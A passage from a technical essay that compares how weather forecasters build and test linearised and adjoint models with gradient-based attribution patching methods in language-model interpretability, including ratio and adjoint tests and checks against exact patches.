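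Adding physics without smoothing can be far worse than leaving physics out. In one of Janisková's examples, the linear model predicted 12-hour wind changes on the order of 100,000 times too large. The best simplification also depends on what forecasters want to predict. In a 1999 comparison for the same date and resolution, the French weather service's schemes gave better linear forecasts of temperature and wind than ECMWF's, but worse forecasts of humidity. Janisková attributes this to the French schemes' better treatment of radiation and worse treatment of convection.

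Simplified physics still left large errors. In *Diagnostics of linear and incremental approximations in 4D-Var*, Trémolet (2003) tested ECMWF's operational system with real analysis increments of up to about 3 degrees and 12 metres per second. At some heights, the relative error was close to 100% after 12 hours, which is about as bad as predicting no change. For temperature near the ground, it exceeded 50% after one hour. Most of this early error disappeared when he ran both the linear and the nonlinear model without physics, so the treatment of physical processes probably caused it.

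His test takes almost no extra computation, because data assimilation already runs the linear model and both nonlinear forecasts. It measures the total error of the linear model as actually used, including errors from lower resolution and missing processes. Differences in how the system prepared the starting states caused an error of 5% to 10% before either forecast began.

### Fitting a linear map to an ensemble

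Instead of simplifying the physics by hand, forecasters can run an ensemble through the full nonlinear model and fit a linear map to the results. Let each column of X be one member's perturbation at the start, and the same column of Y its perturbation at the end. If there are enough members, the matrix with the smallest total squared error is

L = YXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹.

For tanh with perturbations of ±1 and ±3 around 0, the fitted slope is 0.37. For the perturbation of 3, it predicts a change of 1.12, which is closer to the exact 0.995 than the gradient estimate of 3. For the perturbation of 1, it predicts 0.37, but the exact change is 0.76, so the gradient estimate of 1 is closer. The fit gives up accuracy on small perturbations because errors on large ones add more to the total error.

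Fitting is closely related to smoothing, because if the perturbations follow a normal distribution centred on the base point, the best-fitting slope is the average derivative over the perturbed states. In the earlier humidity-threshold example, the exact derivative is 1, but a fit to perturbations that span several teeth of the sawtooth would give a slope close to the average of 0.25.

A global weather model has far more variables than any ensemble has members, so infinitely many matrices would fit the ensemble perfectly. The local ensemble tangent-linear model avoids this problem by fitting a separate regression at each grid point over a short time step. Each regression uses only nearby variables, on the assumption that distant ones can't have an effect within that step. If 60 nearby variables matter, for example, 60 members with independent perturbations are enough to determine the coefficients,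 and more members reduce the noise. Multiplying the matrices for successive steps gives the linear map for a longer forecast, and transposing them gives the adjoint.

The fitted map includes the effects of convection, clouds and every other process in the forecast model, so nobody has to write or maintain linear versions of them. However, it requires running the ensemble, and its coefficients contain sampling noise. Longer time steps need a larger neighbourhood, which requires more ensemble members. The ensemble's perturbations should be about as large as the analysis increments, since the best slope depends on the size of the perturbation.

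This shortcut would be harder to use in a transformer. An MLP layer handles each position separately, but an attention head can connect distant positions in a single layer, so a small neighbourhood isn't enough. A closer equivalent for attribution patching is to learn corrections from a sample of exact patches.

### Changing the backward pass of a language model

Relevance patching (RelP), Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM) and attribution graphs replace parts of the exact derivative with simpler rules. RelP and GIM leave the model's forward pass unchanged, while attribution graphs change it only by replacing the MLP layers with sparse features.

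| Operation | RelP | GIM | Attribution graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Scaling factor held constant | Scaling factor held constant | Scaling factor held constant |
| Attention softmax | Exact derivative | Derivative of a flatter softmax | Attention weights held constant |
| Activation function f(x) | Slope replaced with f(x)/x | Exact derivative | Replaced with sparse features |
| Product in a gated MLP | Gradient halved | Gradient halved | Replaced with sparse features |
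| Query–key product | Exact derivative | Gradient halved | No gradient |

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) takes its rules for modifying the backward pass from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for dividing a network's output among its inputs. It multiplies the change in an activation by a coefficient from the modified backward pass, so it needs the same number of passes as attribution patching.

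The rule for activation functions replaces the derivative with the slope of the line from the origin to the neuron's current point on the activation curve. Because GELU and SiLU are zero at zero input, the rule is exact when an upstream patch reduces the neuron's input to zero. For a GELU neuron whose input falls from 2 to 0, the rule gives the correct change of −1.95, while the exact derivative gives −2.17. If the input falls to −4 instead, the true change is still about −1.95, but the rule gives −5.86. If a patch raises the input from −4 to 2, the rule gives a change of 0.0002 instead of 1.95, so it doesn't fix the false negatives that inactive neurons cause.

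Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on 100 pairs of prompts from the name task, with the two names swapped and a logit difference as the metric. For four of their eight models, the table shows the correlation between each method's estimates and the exact effects, first for attribution patching and then for RelP.

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
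| GPT-2 Small | 0.75, 0.97 | 0.98, 0.96 | 0.20, 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74, 0.85 | 0.46, 0.97 | 0.01, 0.96 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.39, 0.77 | 0.94, 0.96 | 0.91, 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23, 0.55 | 0.40, 0.57 | 0.47, 0.62 |

RelP had a higher correlation than attribution patching in 23 of 24 comparisons across eight models and three kinds of component. The exception was attention outputs in GPT-2 Small, where attribution patching was already accurate.

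The gains for the residual stream fit the earlier analysis by Kramár and colleagues, in which holding the normalisation factor constant worked best for patches that don't change the stream's length. Swapping two names probably changes the stream's direction more than its length, so a different kind of corruption might produce smaller gains.

A correlation doesn't show whether the estimated effects are the right size, since doubling every estimate would leave it unchanged. A few large effects can also largely determine its value. Nanda had already found that, among layer outputs in GPT-2 Small, the first MLP layer was the main one whose effects were poorly approximated, so correcting that layer could account for much of the rise in correlation from 0.20 to 0.99.

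RelP also found circuits of sparse features for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M. They were about as faithful as circuits found using integrated gradients with ten steps. RelP needs rules that suit each architecture, and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues think better rules for attention could improve it further.

### Holding attention fixed

Anthropic researchers introduced attribution graphs in 2025 to trace how features influence one another on a single prompt. The researchers replace the MLP layers with sparse features and hold the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values from that prompt. Each attention head then adds up vectors with fixed weights, and normalisation multiplies by a fixed number, so every path from one feature to the next is linear. A feature's input is therefore exactly the sum of contributions from earlier features, token embeddings, error terms and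 constants.

This sum is exact for one run, but it doesn't predict the effect of changing a feature, because the change may also alter where the model attends. Suppose a head divides its attention weight evenly between two tokens, whose values add 1 and 0 to the logit difference. Raising the first token's score by 1 increases its weight from 0.50 to 0.73, so the exact effect is 0.23. The gradient estimate is 0.25, but the estimate with attention held fixed is zero. Edin and colleagues similarly argue that an older method that treats attention weights as constants may discard crucial information.

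Freezing the attention weights loses less when the softmax is saturated. In the earlier example of a saturated head, the ordinary gradient captured only about a forty-fifth of the effect, so freezing had little to discard. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues list freezing these weights as a possible rule but didn't use it, so their results don't show whether it would bring RelP closer to exact patching.

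Holding attention fixed is similar to running a linear weather model without physics. Forecasters got better results by including smoothed physics than by leaving physics out, which suggests trying a smoothed softmax instead of a frozen one. The comparison has limits because an attribution graph is meant to explain a particular run, while a linear weather model is meant to predict a change.

### Estimating joint effects with GIM

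Edin and colleagues designed GIM to estimate what happens when several interacting parts change together. It smooths the softmax during the backward pass by recomputing it with a temperature of 2, which halves the scores and makes the attention weights more even.

Suppose a head has scores of 5, 5 and 0 for three tokens that contribute 1, 1 and 0 to the metric, so either of the first two can make up for the loss of the other. The table compares the exact changes with estimates from the ordinary gradient formula, calculated first with the original weights and then with the flatter ones.

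| Change | Exact effect | Ordinary gradient | Flatter softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score falls from 5 to 0 | −0.003 | −0.008 | −0.095 |
| Both scores fall from 5 to 0 | −0.330 | −0.017 | −0.189 |

The flatter softmax is much better for the joint change but much worse for the single change. Edin and colleagues found this kind of redundancy in every input they examined, on average between 65 and 1,200 times per input. GIM assumes that a perturbation affects all the interacting scores. They call this assumption naive because it may not hold for every input or perturbation.

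GIM also halves the gradient at products, because a change to a shared input affects both factors. In the earlier example, with a query of 12 and a key of 15, the ordinary gradient estimates that removing their shared input lowers the product by 360, and halving gives the correct value of 180. If the input falls only by half, the product falls by 135. The ordinary gradient estimates 180 and GIM estimates 90, so both are off by 45. The ordinary gradient is more accurate for changes smaller than this. When a change affects only the query or only the key, the ordinary gradient is exact for a change of any size, and GIM gives half the true effect.

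### Better circuits, worse estimates for single heads

On the MIB benchmark, GIM's circuits had an average score of 2.13, compared with 0.93 for attribution patching and 1.56 for EAP-IG. The score is the share of the full model's performance that a method's circuits retain, averaged over a range of circuit sizes. A method whose circuits matched the full model at every size would score 1. GIM scores above 1 because its circuits leave out components that work against the right answer, so they favour that answer more strongly than the full model does.

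A second MIB score measures how far the circuits' performance is from the full model's, so lower is better. GIM and EAP-IG both scored 0.07, and attribution patching scored 0.08. For this score, the benchmark selects components by the absolute size of their effect. Edin and colleagues object that this penalises a method for correctly identifying harmful components.

Zhang and Wang got very different results when they tested GIM on single attention heads. Its estimates for the five most important heads were significantly worse than attribution patching's on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. On the name task in GPT-2, GIM's error was 54.7%, compared with 18.1% for attribution patching. Yet GIM's circuit score on the same task and model was 2.24, while attribution patching's was 1.20.

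These results are compatible because testing a circuit means corrupting everything outside it at once, while an exact patch changes one component. A method that is accurate for single components may therefore leave out both members of a pair that can replace each other. GIM gives both components larger scores, which are too large for individual patches but help keep at least one of the two in the circuit.

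Zhang and Wang's own circuit results support this explanation. Their five-step correction, which estimates the effect of patching each edge separately, is much more accurate than GIM on single heads. But in the six settings where both methods have published circuit scores, GIM scored higher in five and tied in the sixth. On multiple-choice questions with Qwen2.5-0.5B, for example, GIM scored 2.47 and the five-step correction scored 1.33. Neither method was consistently better on distance from the full model.

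Exact patching of single edges gives less clear evidence. On the name task in GPT-2, it scored 2.30, slightly above GIM. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, it scored only 1.21, well below GIM's 2.02, which would fit the explanation. But the five-step correction scored 1.76 there, and an approximation shouldn't do so much better than the effects it approximates. The circuits from exact patching were also unusually far from the full model's performance (0.49, compared with 0.15 for attribution patching), so something other than joint effects may have lowered the score.

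The tests on heads may also be unfair to GIM, because Zhang and Wang describe implementing only its change to the softmax, without the normalisation and halving rules. In Edin and colleagues' tests of how well GIM identifies important input words, removing the softmax change usually made less difference than removing either of the other two rules. On yes-or-no questions with Gemma-2-2B, removing the softmax change lowered one score from 0.59 to 0.53, while removing the normalisation rule lowered it to 0.37 and removing halving lowered it to 0.09.

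Even the softmax change doesn't always make single-head estimates worse. In a separate test on Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang found that it reduced the error across attention heads from 4.4% to 2.6%. The added error may therefore be concentrated in the most important heads, which matter most for screening. A researcher could distinguish between these explanations by running the full version of GIM on one set of heads and comparing its estimates with exact patches of each head alone and of all the heads together.

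## Testing the derivative itself, with neural weather models as a case

A gradient estimate can disagree with an exact patch because the network is nonlinear or because the gradient is wrong. A bug in the code that reads or changes activations can produce a plausible number that isn't the derivative of the metric. Comparing the estimate with the exact result at full patch size can't distinguish these causes, because even a correct derivative can predict the effect of a large patch badly. Forecasters therefore test the derivative on its own before asking for how large a perturbation it stays accurate.

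### The ratio test

The ratio test compares actual and predicted changes for smaller and smaller perturbations. For attribution patching, it would work like this:

1. Choose a base point a and a perturbation δ, and calculate the gradient estimate ∇M(a)·δ.
2. Run the network at a + αδ for α = 1, 0.1, 0.01 and so on, recording the change in the metric each time.
3. Divide each change by α∇M(a)·δ.

If the derivative is correct and the metric is smooth, the ratio's distance from 1 shrinks in proportion to α. Eventually the change becomes too small for the computer's number format to represent accurately, and rounding error dominates the ratio.

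The table applies the test to the earlier example, with a gradient of 2, a second derivative of −1, a perturbation of 0.8 and a metric that starts at 3 logits. Double precision stores about 16 digits, single precision about 7, and bfloat16, which is common in language models, only two or three. In the last column, the arithmetic is accurate but the gradient estimate is 1.2 instead of 1.6, because the backward pass leaves out one path.

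| α | Change in metric | Double precision | Single precision | bfloat16 | One path missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.801 | 1.067 |
| 0.1 | 0.157 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.977 | 1.307 |
| 0.01 | 0.0160 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.977 | 1.331 |
| 0.001 | 0.00160 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 | 1.333 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 1.60 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0 | 1.333 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 1.60 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.000 | 1.490 | 0 | 1.333 |

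Between 2 and 4, bfloat16 can only store multiples of 1/64, so the smaller perturbations don't change the metric. These figures come from rounding only the final metric. A real model rounds in every layer, which adds more noise, so it makes sense to run the test in single or double precision.

A gradient can miss a path because software such as PyTorch lets programmers detach a value, which makes the backward pass treat it as a constant. The ratio then approaches the wrong number, here 1.333 instead of 1. At full size, the faulty gradient is closer to the exact effect than the correct one is (a ratio of 1.067 against 0.800), so someone who compared them only with exact patches would have preferred the faulty one. RelP, GIM and attribution graphs change the backward pass on purpose, so their ratios generally shouldn't approach 1. Researchers using these methods can check the rest of the code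 by running the test with those changes switched off.

Other bugs come from hooks, the functions that read or overwrite activations while the network runs. They affect the ratio in different ways:

- If a hook changes a copy of the activation that later layers never use, the ratio is 0 at every α, including 1.
- If the hook changes one token position but the code reads the gradient at another, the ratio usually settles at some arbitrary value.
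- If the code runs the same prompt twice without clearing the gradients, they double and the ratio settles at ½.
- If the two runs differ in some other way, for example because random dropout is still on, the change doesn't shrink with α and the ratio grows roughly as 1/α.

Weather models produce a field of values, so forecasters often divide the norm of the actual change by the norm of the linear response, as in *Checking algorithm "TangentTest"*, from the documentation for the open-source simulation platform SALOME. That ratio can approach 1 even if the linear response points in the wrong direction. A stricter test subtracts the linear response from the actual change and measures how fast the remainder shrinks. The documentation for dolfin-adjoint, a tool for differentiating simulations, recommends halving the step repeatedly and checking that the remainder falls by a factor of four each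 time. In the example above, the remainder for the correct gradient is 0.32α², so it falls from 0.32 to 0.08 to 0.02 as α goes from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25. For the gradient with the missing path, the remainder eventually only halves each time.

The size of the remainder at α = 1 is the linearisation error, and the rate at which the remainder shrinks with α shows whether the derivative is correct. SALOME's *Checking algorithm "LinearityTest"* uses the remainder in both ways. It also treats a quadratic decrease in a second formula, the sum of the responses to opposite perturbations, as proof of a correct gradient, but that formula doesn't contain the gradient, so its decrease can't prove the gradient correct.

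### The adjoint test

The adjoint test checks that the backward calculation is the exact transpose of the forward one. If L is the tangent-linear model and L* its adjoint, then for any vectors x and y,

⟨Lx, y⟩ = ⟨x, L*y⟩.

A forecaster picks vectors x and y at random, runs the tangent-linear model on x and the adjoint on y, and compares the inner product of the first output with y to the inner product of x with the second output. The two are equal in exact arithmetic, so they must agree to within rounding error whatever the size of the vectors. In an example from Chrust, they agree in their first 15 digits. He writes that the most common errors in adjoint code include forgetting to set adjoint variables to zero and using slightly different trajectories in the two models.

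He also warns that a perfect adjoint can accompany an imperfect tangent-linear model. If both leave out the same process, they are still transposes of each other and pass the adjoint test. The same can happen in a neural network. *Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP* (2025) explains that automatic differentiation has a forward mode equivalent to the tangent-linear model and a reverse mode equivalent to the adjoint. Suppose the metric is 2x₁ + 3x₂ and a programmer has detached x₂. For the perturbation (1, 1), forward mode gives 2. Reverse mode gives the gradient (2, 0), whose product with (1, 1) is also 2, so the adjoint test passes. But the true change is 5, so the ratio test gives 5/2 = 2.5. The ratio test is therefore more useful for ordinary attribution patching, while the adjoint test is mainly for researchers who write their own backward code.

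### Correct derivatives with unphysical responses

Neural weather models learn to forecast from past weather instead of solving physical equations, and they can be linearised by automatic differentiation. In *Ensemble methods for neural network-based weather forecasts*, Scher and Messori (2020) made an early check of such a derivative. Their network forecast a single variable, the geopotential at 500 hectopascals, in six-hour steps. They applied perturbations of several sizes to its input along the leading singular vector, and compared the linear response, averaged over the area, with the average difference between two network runs. The two agreed reasonably well, but only for small perturbations. Averaging over an area can also hide errors that cancel. They considered it more serious that the network's forecast errors didn't grow exponentially with time, as they must in a chaotic system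 like the atmosphere.

Tian, Holdaway and Kleist (2024), in *Exploring the Use of Machine Learning Weather Models in Data Assimilation*, applied both tests to six-hour forecasts from GraphCast, a much more capable model from Google DeepMind. They scaled the perturbations by 10⁻⁴ and plotted the actual change at each grid point against the linear prediction. The fitted slope was 1.0 for temperature and 0.997 for humidity, and the inner products in the adjoint test agreed to 15 digits, so the derivative was correct.

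GraphCast's derivative still looked physically wrong. Tian and colleagues compared GraphCast with MPAS-A, a physical model that has its own tangent-linear and adjoint versions, by changing the west–east wind at one point in the core of a jet stream. In both models, the disturbance spread downstream. In GraphCast, however, a strong response also remained at the original point six hours later and extended far above and below it, even though air moving at 50 metres per second travels about 1,000 kilometres in that time. One possible reason is that GraphCast forecasts by adding a predicted change to its latest input, so its derivative contains a copy of the perturbation unless the network has learned to cancel it.

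The adjoints also differed in how the temperature at a point depended on conditions six hours earlier. In MPAS-A's, it depended on temperatures upstream, while in GraphCast's it depended only on the temperature at the same point. GraphCast's sensitivities to humidity were also about ten times stronger than MPAS-A's. NeuralGCM is a hybrid that solves the equations for large-scale flow and uses networks for processes such as cloud formation. Its adjoint showed sensible upstream patterns but also noise at various heights, especially in temperature.

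MPAS-A is an imperfect reference because its linear version leaves out convection, radiation and other small-scale processes, some of which respond to humidity. The units may also exaggerate the difference. GraphCast's strongest humidity sensitivities were mostly above the 250-hectopascal level, where the air is so dry that realistic changes in humidity are tiny and may have little effect even when the sensitivity per unit is large.

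Nonlinear runs point to the same problem in the network itself. In *Assimilating Observed Surface Pressure into ML Weather Prediction Models* (2024), a local perturbation in a physical model set off a gravity wave, a ripple that spreads outwards through the air. GraphCast produced no such wave, and its response was much too strong and extended too far vertically. These runs used no derivative, so differentiation can't have caused the error.

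The comparison with interpretability fails here because a forecaster uses the network as a substitute for the atmosphere, while an interpretability researcher studies the network itself. An unphysical gradient is therefore an error for the forecaster even if it is the network's true derivative, whereas a strange gradient that passes the ratio test is a fact about the network the researcher is studying.

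### Good forecasts with misleading gradients

A network can match a function closely and still have very different slopes from it. Suppose the true relationship is y = x and a network has learned y = x + 0.01 sin(1000x). Its forecast is never off by more than 0.01, but its slope ranges from −9 to 11. Inputs that always vary together cause a similar problem. If the temperatures x₁ and x₂ at two neighbouring heights are always equal in the training data, a network that computes 5x₁ − 4x₂ forecasts exactly as well as one that computes x₁. Its sensitivities of 5 and −4 only show up when one temperature changes without the other, as in a perturbation at a single grid point.

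Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, measured this mismatch in a network that emulates Lorenz-63, a chaotic three-variable model of convection. They could calculate the true sensitivities because the equations of Lorenz-63 are known. The network explained 99.99% of the variance in its test data, yet its sensitivities could be furthest from the true ones where its forecasts were most accurate.

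In the workshop talk *Data Assimilation in the era of the AI revolution*, Penny (2026) blamed the usual training objective, mean squared error. A network that minimises it learns the average of all the outcomes that could follow from its input. Small differences that grow chaotically mostly disappear from that average, so the network's derivative is weak in the directions in which real perturbations grow. Penny calls this a "dead" Jacobian and expects hybrids like NeuralGCM to do better. His argument fits the missing exponential growth in Scher and Messori's network, but it doesn't explain why some of GraphCast's responses are too strong.

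The gradients are still useful. In *Predictability Limit of the 2021 Pacific Northwest Heatwave From Deep‐Learning Sensitivity Analysis*, Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast's gradients to repeatedly adjust the starting state of a forecast, and reduced the ten-day forecast error over the region by more than 90%. Every gradient is a linearisation, although *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model* (2025) describes this approach as needing no explicit linearisation. The method works at ten days because it takes a new gradient after each adjustment, as outer loops do in data assimilation.

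*Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026) extends such gradients to windows of up to 32 days, or 128 GraphCast steps. Although a gradient can be computed over that window, it may not predict the effect of a finite change so far ahead. A lower forecast error alone also doesn't prove that the adjusted starting state is more realistic, since the adjustment can also compensate for errors in GraphCast.

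Forecasters already use derivatives of neural networks in physical models. Hatfield, Chantry and colleagues, in *Building tangent-linear and adjoint models for data assimilation with neural networks*, proposed training a network to imitate one physical process and then differentiating the network, which avoids writing linear code by hand. Xiao, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation of tangent linear and adjoint models for neural networks*, used this method for gravity-wave drag in China's global forecast model. They say the derivative must be checked, but the accuracy figures they give are for forecasts, such as an average difference of 0.013 degrees in mid-level temperature after six hours. As the examples above show, accurate forecasts are weak evidence that the derivative is accurate.

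### Training a network to match the adjoint

If the physical model's derivative is available, a network can learn it along with the forecast. Chennault, Popov and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Machine Learning Surrogate Models for Variational Data Assimilation Using Derivative Information*, did this for Lorenz-63. Write F for the physical model, N for the network, and J_F and J_N for their Jacobians. The training loss, averaged over the training states, is

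‖N(x) − F(x)‖² + λ‖J_N(x) − J_F(x)‖²,

where λ sets the weight of the derivative. They then used each network in place of the physical model in 4D-Var. The table gives root-mean-square errors on new data, where the analysis error is the error in the states that 4D-Var estimates.

| Training | Forecast error | Adjoint error | Analysis error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts only | 0.48 | 0.97 | 1.08 |
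| Forecasts and full Jacobian | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.84 |
| Forecasts and Jacobian times random vectors | 0.44 | 1.12 | 0.97 |
| Separate networks for forecast and adjoint | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.97 |
| No network (physical model) | – | – | 0.83 |

Matching the full Jacobian made the analysis almost as good as with the physical model and also improved the forecasts. Each Jacobian gave the network nine extra numbers to learn from, describing how the system behaves near a training state.

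The separate networks had the most accurate adjoint but a worse analysis. The minimisation used the forecast network to calculate the misfit and the adjoint network to set the direction of each step. Because the adjoint network wasn't the derivative of the forecast network, it sometimes gave a direction that increased the misfit, and the search stalled. For minimisation, a gradient has to be consistent with the function being minimised as well as physically accurate.

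The full Jacobian of a real weather model is too large to store. Chennault and colleagues calculate that it would take up 8 exabytes for a billion variables. An adjoint can compute the product of the transposed Jacobian and a vector far more easily, so they also tried training on products with random vectors. Surprisingly, this made the adjoint error slightly worse than training on forecasts alone. The small weight they gave this loss may explain the result. Averaged over many random vectors of the kind they used, the mismatch in the products equals the mismatch in the full Jacobian, so the two losses should push the network in the same direction. But they chose each weight to give the best analysis, which led to 0.001 for the products and about 33 for the full Jacobian.

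A language model has no outside reference of this kind, since its own derivative is the one researchers want. The nearest equivalent is in attribution graphs, where sparse features replace MLP layers. If these features are trained only to reproduce a layer's output, their derivatives can differ from the layer's. The ratio test wouldn't reveal this, because it would compare the replacement with itself. Researchers could instead multiply the layer's Jacobian and the replacement's by the same random vectors, compare the results, and add any mismatch to the training loss.

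## Checking estimates against exact interventions

By 2003, several studies had concluded that linear forecasts stay valid for about 36 hours to three days, depending on the scale of the weather. Most had used small perturbations, typically at most 1 degree and 1 metre per second, in models much coarser than those used for daily forecasts. Trémolet instead tested ECMWF's linear model as the assimilation system used it, with real analysis increments, which were several times larger, and compared the results with the full-resolution forecast model. The relative error came close to 100% after 12 hours, and most of the early error disappeared when physics was left out.

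The ratio test couldn't have revealed these errors because it shrinks the perturbation and requires the linear and nonlinear models to have the same resolution and physics. Trémolet also ran the forecast model once with the increment added and once with it subtracted. The mismatch between the two responses, called relative nonlinearity, also approached 100% after 12 hours. If that nonlinearity was mostly quadratic, even a perfect tangent-linear model would have had an error of about 50%, so better linear physics could have removed only part of the error. He cautioned that the forecast model was still adjusting to its new starting state during those hours, so the atmosphere itself may behave more linearly.

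Trémolet also ran a simpler check, setting the increment to zero, which exposed a fault in the set-up. Two successive forecasts should then have been identical, but they differed, mainly because the system removed excess humidity from the second starting state but not from the first. The equivalent check for a network is to patch an activation with its own value, which should leave the metric unchanged.

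A test therefore has to use the perturbations, settings and code of the study it is meant to support. For example, Zhang and Wang's second-order correction usually removed 78% to 90% of the error on the language model Pythia-1B, but only 12% in one run with unusually long perturbations.

How much error is acceptable depends on the use. Trémolet mapped one increment after six hours. The linear and nonlinear versions still had similar patterns in the middle of the atmosphere, where the error was 50%, but not near the ground, where it was 88%. Since the system also produced good forecasts, he judged errors of around 50% acceptable in practice. An error of that size might be tolerable for choosing which components to patch, but not for publishing the size of an effect.

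### Patching the top-ranked components

Researchers usually check attribution patching estimates by patching components exactly, in order from the largest absolute estimate to the smallest. Kramár and colleagues call this verification. It identifies false positives but misses false negatives, which rank below the point where the researcher stops.

Suppose 20 of a model's 10,000 components have large effects, and 17 of them are among the 100 with the largest estimates. Verifying those 100 gives the exact effects of the 17 and rules out the other 83, but the results would be the same if the model had only 17 important components. Small exact effects near the end of the verified list don't show that every important component was found, because a saturated component can have a large effect but an estimate near zero, and so rank anywhere below the cut-off.

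The errors in the estimates that have been checked are also a poor guide to the errors in the rest. Zhang and colleagues patched the MLP neurons with the largest estimates in each layer they studied, then added the median error of those neurons to every other estimate. Across three models and three tasks, this made the estimates worse in eight of nine cases. On Gemma-2-9B, it nearly doubled the average error on two of the three tasks.

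### Random samples and random subsets

To find false negatives, a researcher has to patch components with low estimates, and the simplest way to choose them is at random. Suppose the researcher patches 300 components chosen at random from those not yet verified, and none has an effect above the threshold for importance. If a fraction q of the unverified components were above the threshold, the chance of finding none in the sample would be (1 − q)³⁰⁰. This equals 5% when q is 0.0099, so the researcher can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the unverified components are above the threshold. In a million components, that could still be almost 10,000. If one of the 300 had been above the threshold, the limit would rise to about 1.6%.

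Random sampling measures how common misses are, but it is an inefficient way to find rare ones. If a million components include ten misses, a researcher would have to patch about 259,000 randomly chosen components to have a 95% chance of finding at least one miss. If there were only one miss, the researcher would have to patch 950,000 components for the same chance of finding it.

Kramár and colleagues patch many components together so that each forward pass contributes to the estimate for every component they test. They set aside the top-ranked components, put each of the others into a random subset with probability p, patch the whole subset and record the change in the metric. After m such runs, they estimate a component's effect as the average change when the subset included it minus the average change when it didn't.

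They then work out an upper limit on the size of the largest missed effect. For a threshold θ, they test the hypothesis that a component's effect is at least θ. The limit is the smallest θ at which they can reject this hypothesis for every component in the pool. A random sample instead gives a limit on the number of misses.

If effects add up, the standard error of each estimate on a single prompt pair is approximately

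√(Σc²/m),

where Σc² is the sum of the squared effects in the pool. Suppose the pool has 600,000 components with effects of about 0.001 logits, so that Σc² is 0.6. With 20,000 runs, the standard error is 0.0055. By chance alone, the most extreme of 600,000 estimates would be about 4.8 standard errors from zero, and 95% confidence requires another 1.6, which puts the limit at about 0.035 logits. Patching every component separately would take 30 times as many runs. The formula also shows why it helps to remove the largest effects first. Leaving in a few components whose squared effects total 5 would triple the standard error.

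This test assumes that effects add up, which is its main weakness. Kramár and colleagues show that if components interact in pairs, the estimate for a component is off by p times the sum of its interactions with all the others. In the earlier example with the metric s + b − sb, either component can replace the other, so each has an exact effect of zero. Patching both lowers the metric by 1, so with p = 0.1 the estimate for each is −0.1. Here the error usefully reveals a backup that an exact patch of either component alone would miss. But an interaction can also hide a real effect by cancelling it. A small p keeps this error small. It also adds little noise as long as each component still appears in enough subsets, because p doesn't appear in the formula for the standard error.

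### Learning the errors from a few exact patches

Exact patches can also improve the estimates for components that nobody patches. In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues introduced Guided-AP, which relies on two regularities described earlier: errors on one prompt mostly have the same sign, and a component's error tends to recur from prompt to prompt. For a single prompt, the method works through one MLP layer at a time:

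1. Rank the neurons by absolute estimate and divide them into eight equal groups.
2. Draw eight neurons at random from each group and patch these 64 exactly.
3. Of the other neurons, patch the 192 with the largest estimates.
4. Add the median error of the 64 randomly drawn neurons to every remaining estimate.

This reduced the average error by 17% to 26% on three tasks in Gemma-2-9B, compared with spending the same running time on verification alone. The reduction was 11% to 24% in Qwen3 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

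These errors were small even before correction. On 30 name-task prompts, the total error of plain attribution patching was 1.5% of the total effect. Verification reduced it to 1.3% and Guided-AP to 0.95%. With or without the correction, attribution patching nearly always found the ten largest effects, so Guided-AP mainly improves the estimates of small effects. This helps a researcher who wants to compare or add up many small effects, but hardly helps one looking for a few important neurons.

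Rounding could explain part of an error this small. Every effect is a difference from the same clean run, so a rounding error in that run shifts all the effects equally and looks like a shared error. Zhang and colleagues checked this by calculating the final logits in double precision. The original corrections gave gains of only 10% to 23% on Gemma when scored against these more precise effects. When they recalculated the exact patches in the same way, the gains returned to between 16% and 25%. Rounding in the last step is therefore not the main cause of the shared error, but the rest of the network still ran in single precision.

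A second version of Guided-AP corrects estimates of attention heads' average effects over many prompts. Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 exact patches on 50 calibration prompts, calculated the average error for each measured head, and added it to that head's average estimate on 100 new prompts. On factual completion, this cut the error of the average effects by 75% in Qwen3-8B and 79% in Qwen2.5-7B, even though it corrected only 13% and 18% of the heads. Using the average exact effects from the calibration prompts instead gave at least about six times as much error, probably because a head's effect varies more between prompts than the error of its estimate does.

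On the name task in Qwen2.5-7B, the same correction raised the error by 52%, probably because the heads to patch on each prompt were chosen by the size of their estimates. A head's measured errors therefore came mostly from prompts where its estimate was large. Suppose a head's error is 0.3 on the 20% of prompts where its estimate is large and −0.05 on the rest. Its true average error is 0.02, but the correction adds 0.3 and leaves an error of 0.28. A correction helps only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice as large. Patching the chosen heads on randomly selected prompts would avoid this bias.

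The correction is also worthwhile only in long studies. Zhang and colleagues project that, where it helps, it justifies its extra computation after about 500 to 2,700 prompts. For a study of 100 prompts, verifying more heads was better than applying the correction in every case. Using the learned errors to choose which heads to verify was no more reliable. With 16 patches per prompt in a projected study of 10,000 prompts, this method reduced the error on the name task by 12% in Qwen3-8B but raised it by 29% in Qwen2.5-7B.

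### Agreement differs between models

Good agreement between estimated and exact effects in one model is weak evidence of good agreement in another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* compares estimates with exact patches in two robot-control models, using the same tasks and patching attention outputs in the part of each model that generates movements. The correlation between estimated and exact effects was 0.946 for GR00T N1.7 but 0.089 for π₀.₅, which is not significantly different from zero. Leaving out the direction words raised the correlation for π₀.₅ only to 0.097.

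The two models receive instructions differently. π₀.₅ shares its attention layers with a language model, while GR00T has separate layers for the instruction. With only two models, and exact patches on only some layers, we can't tell whether this difference explains the result.

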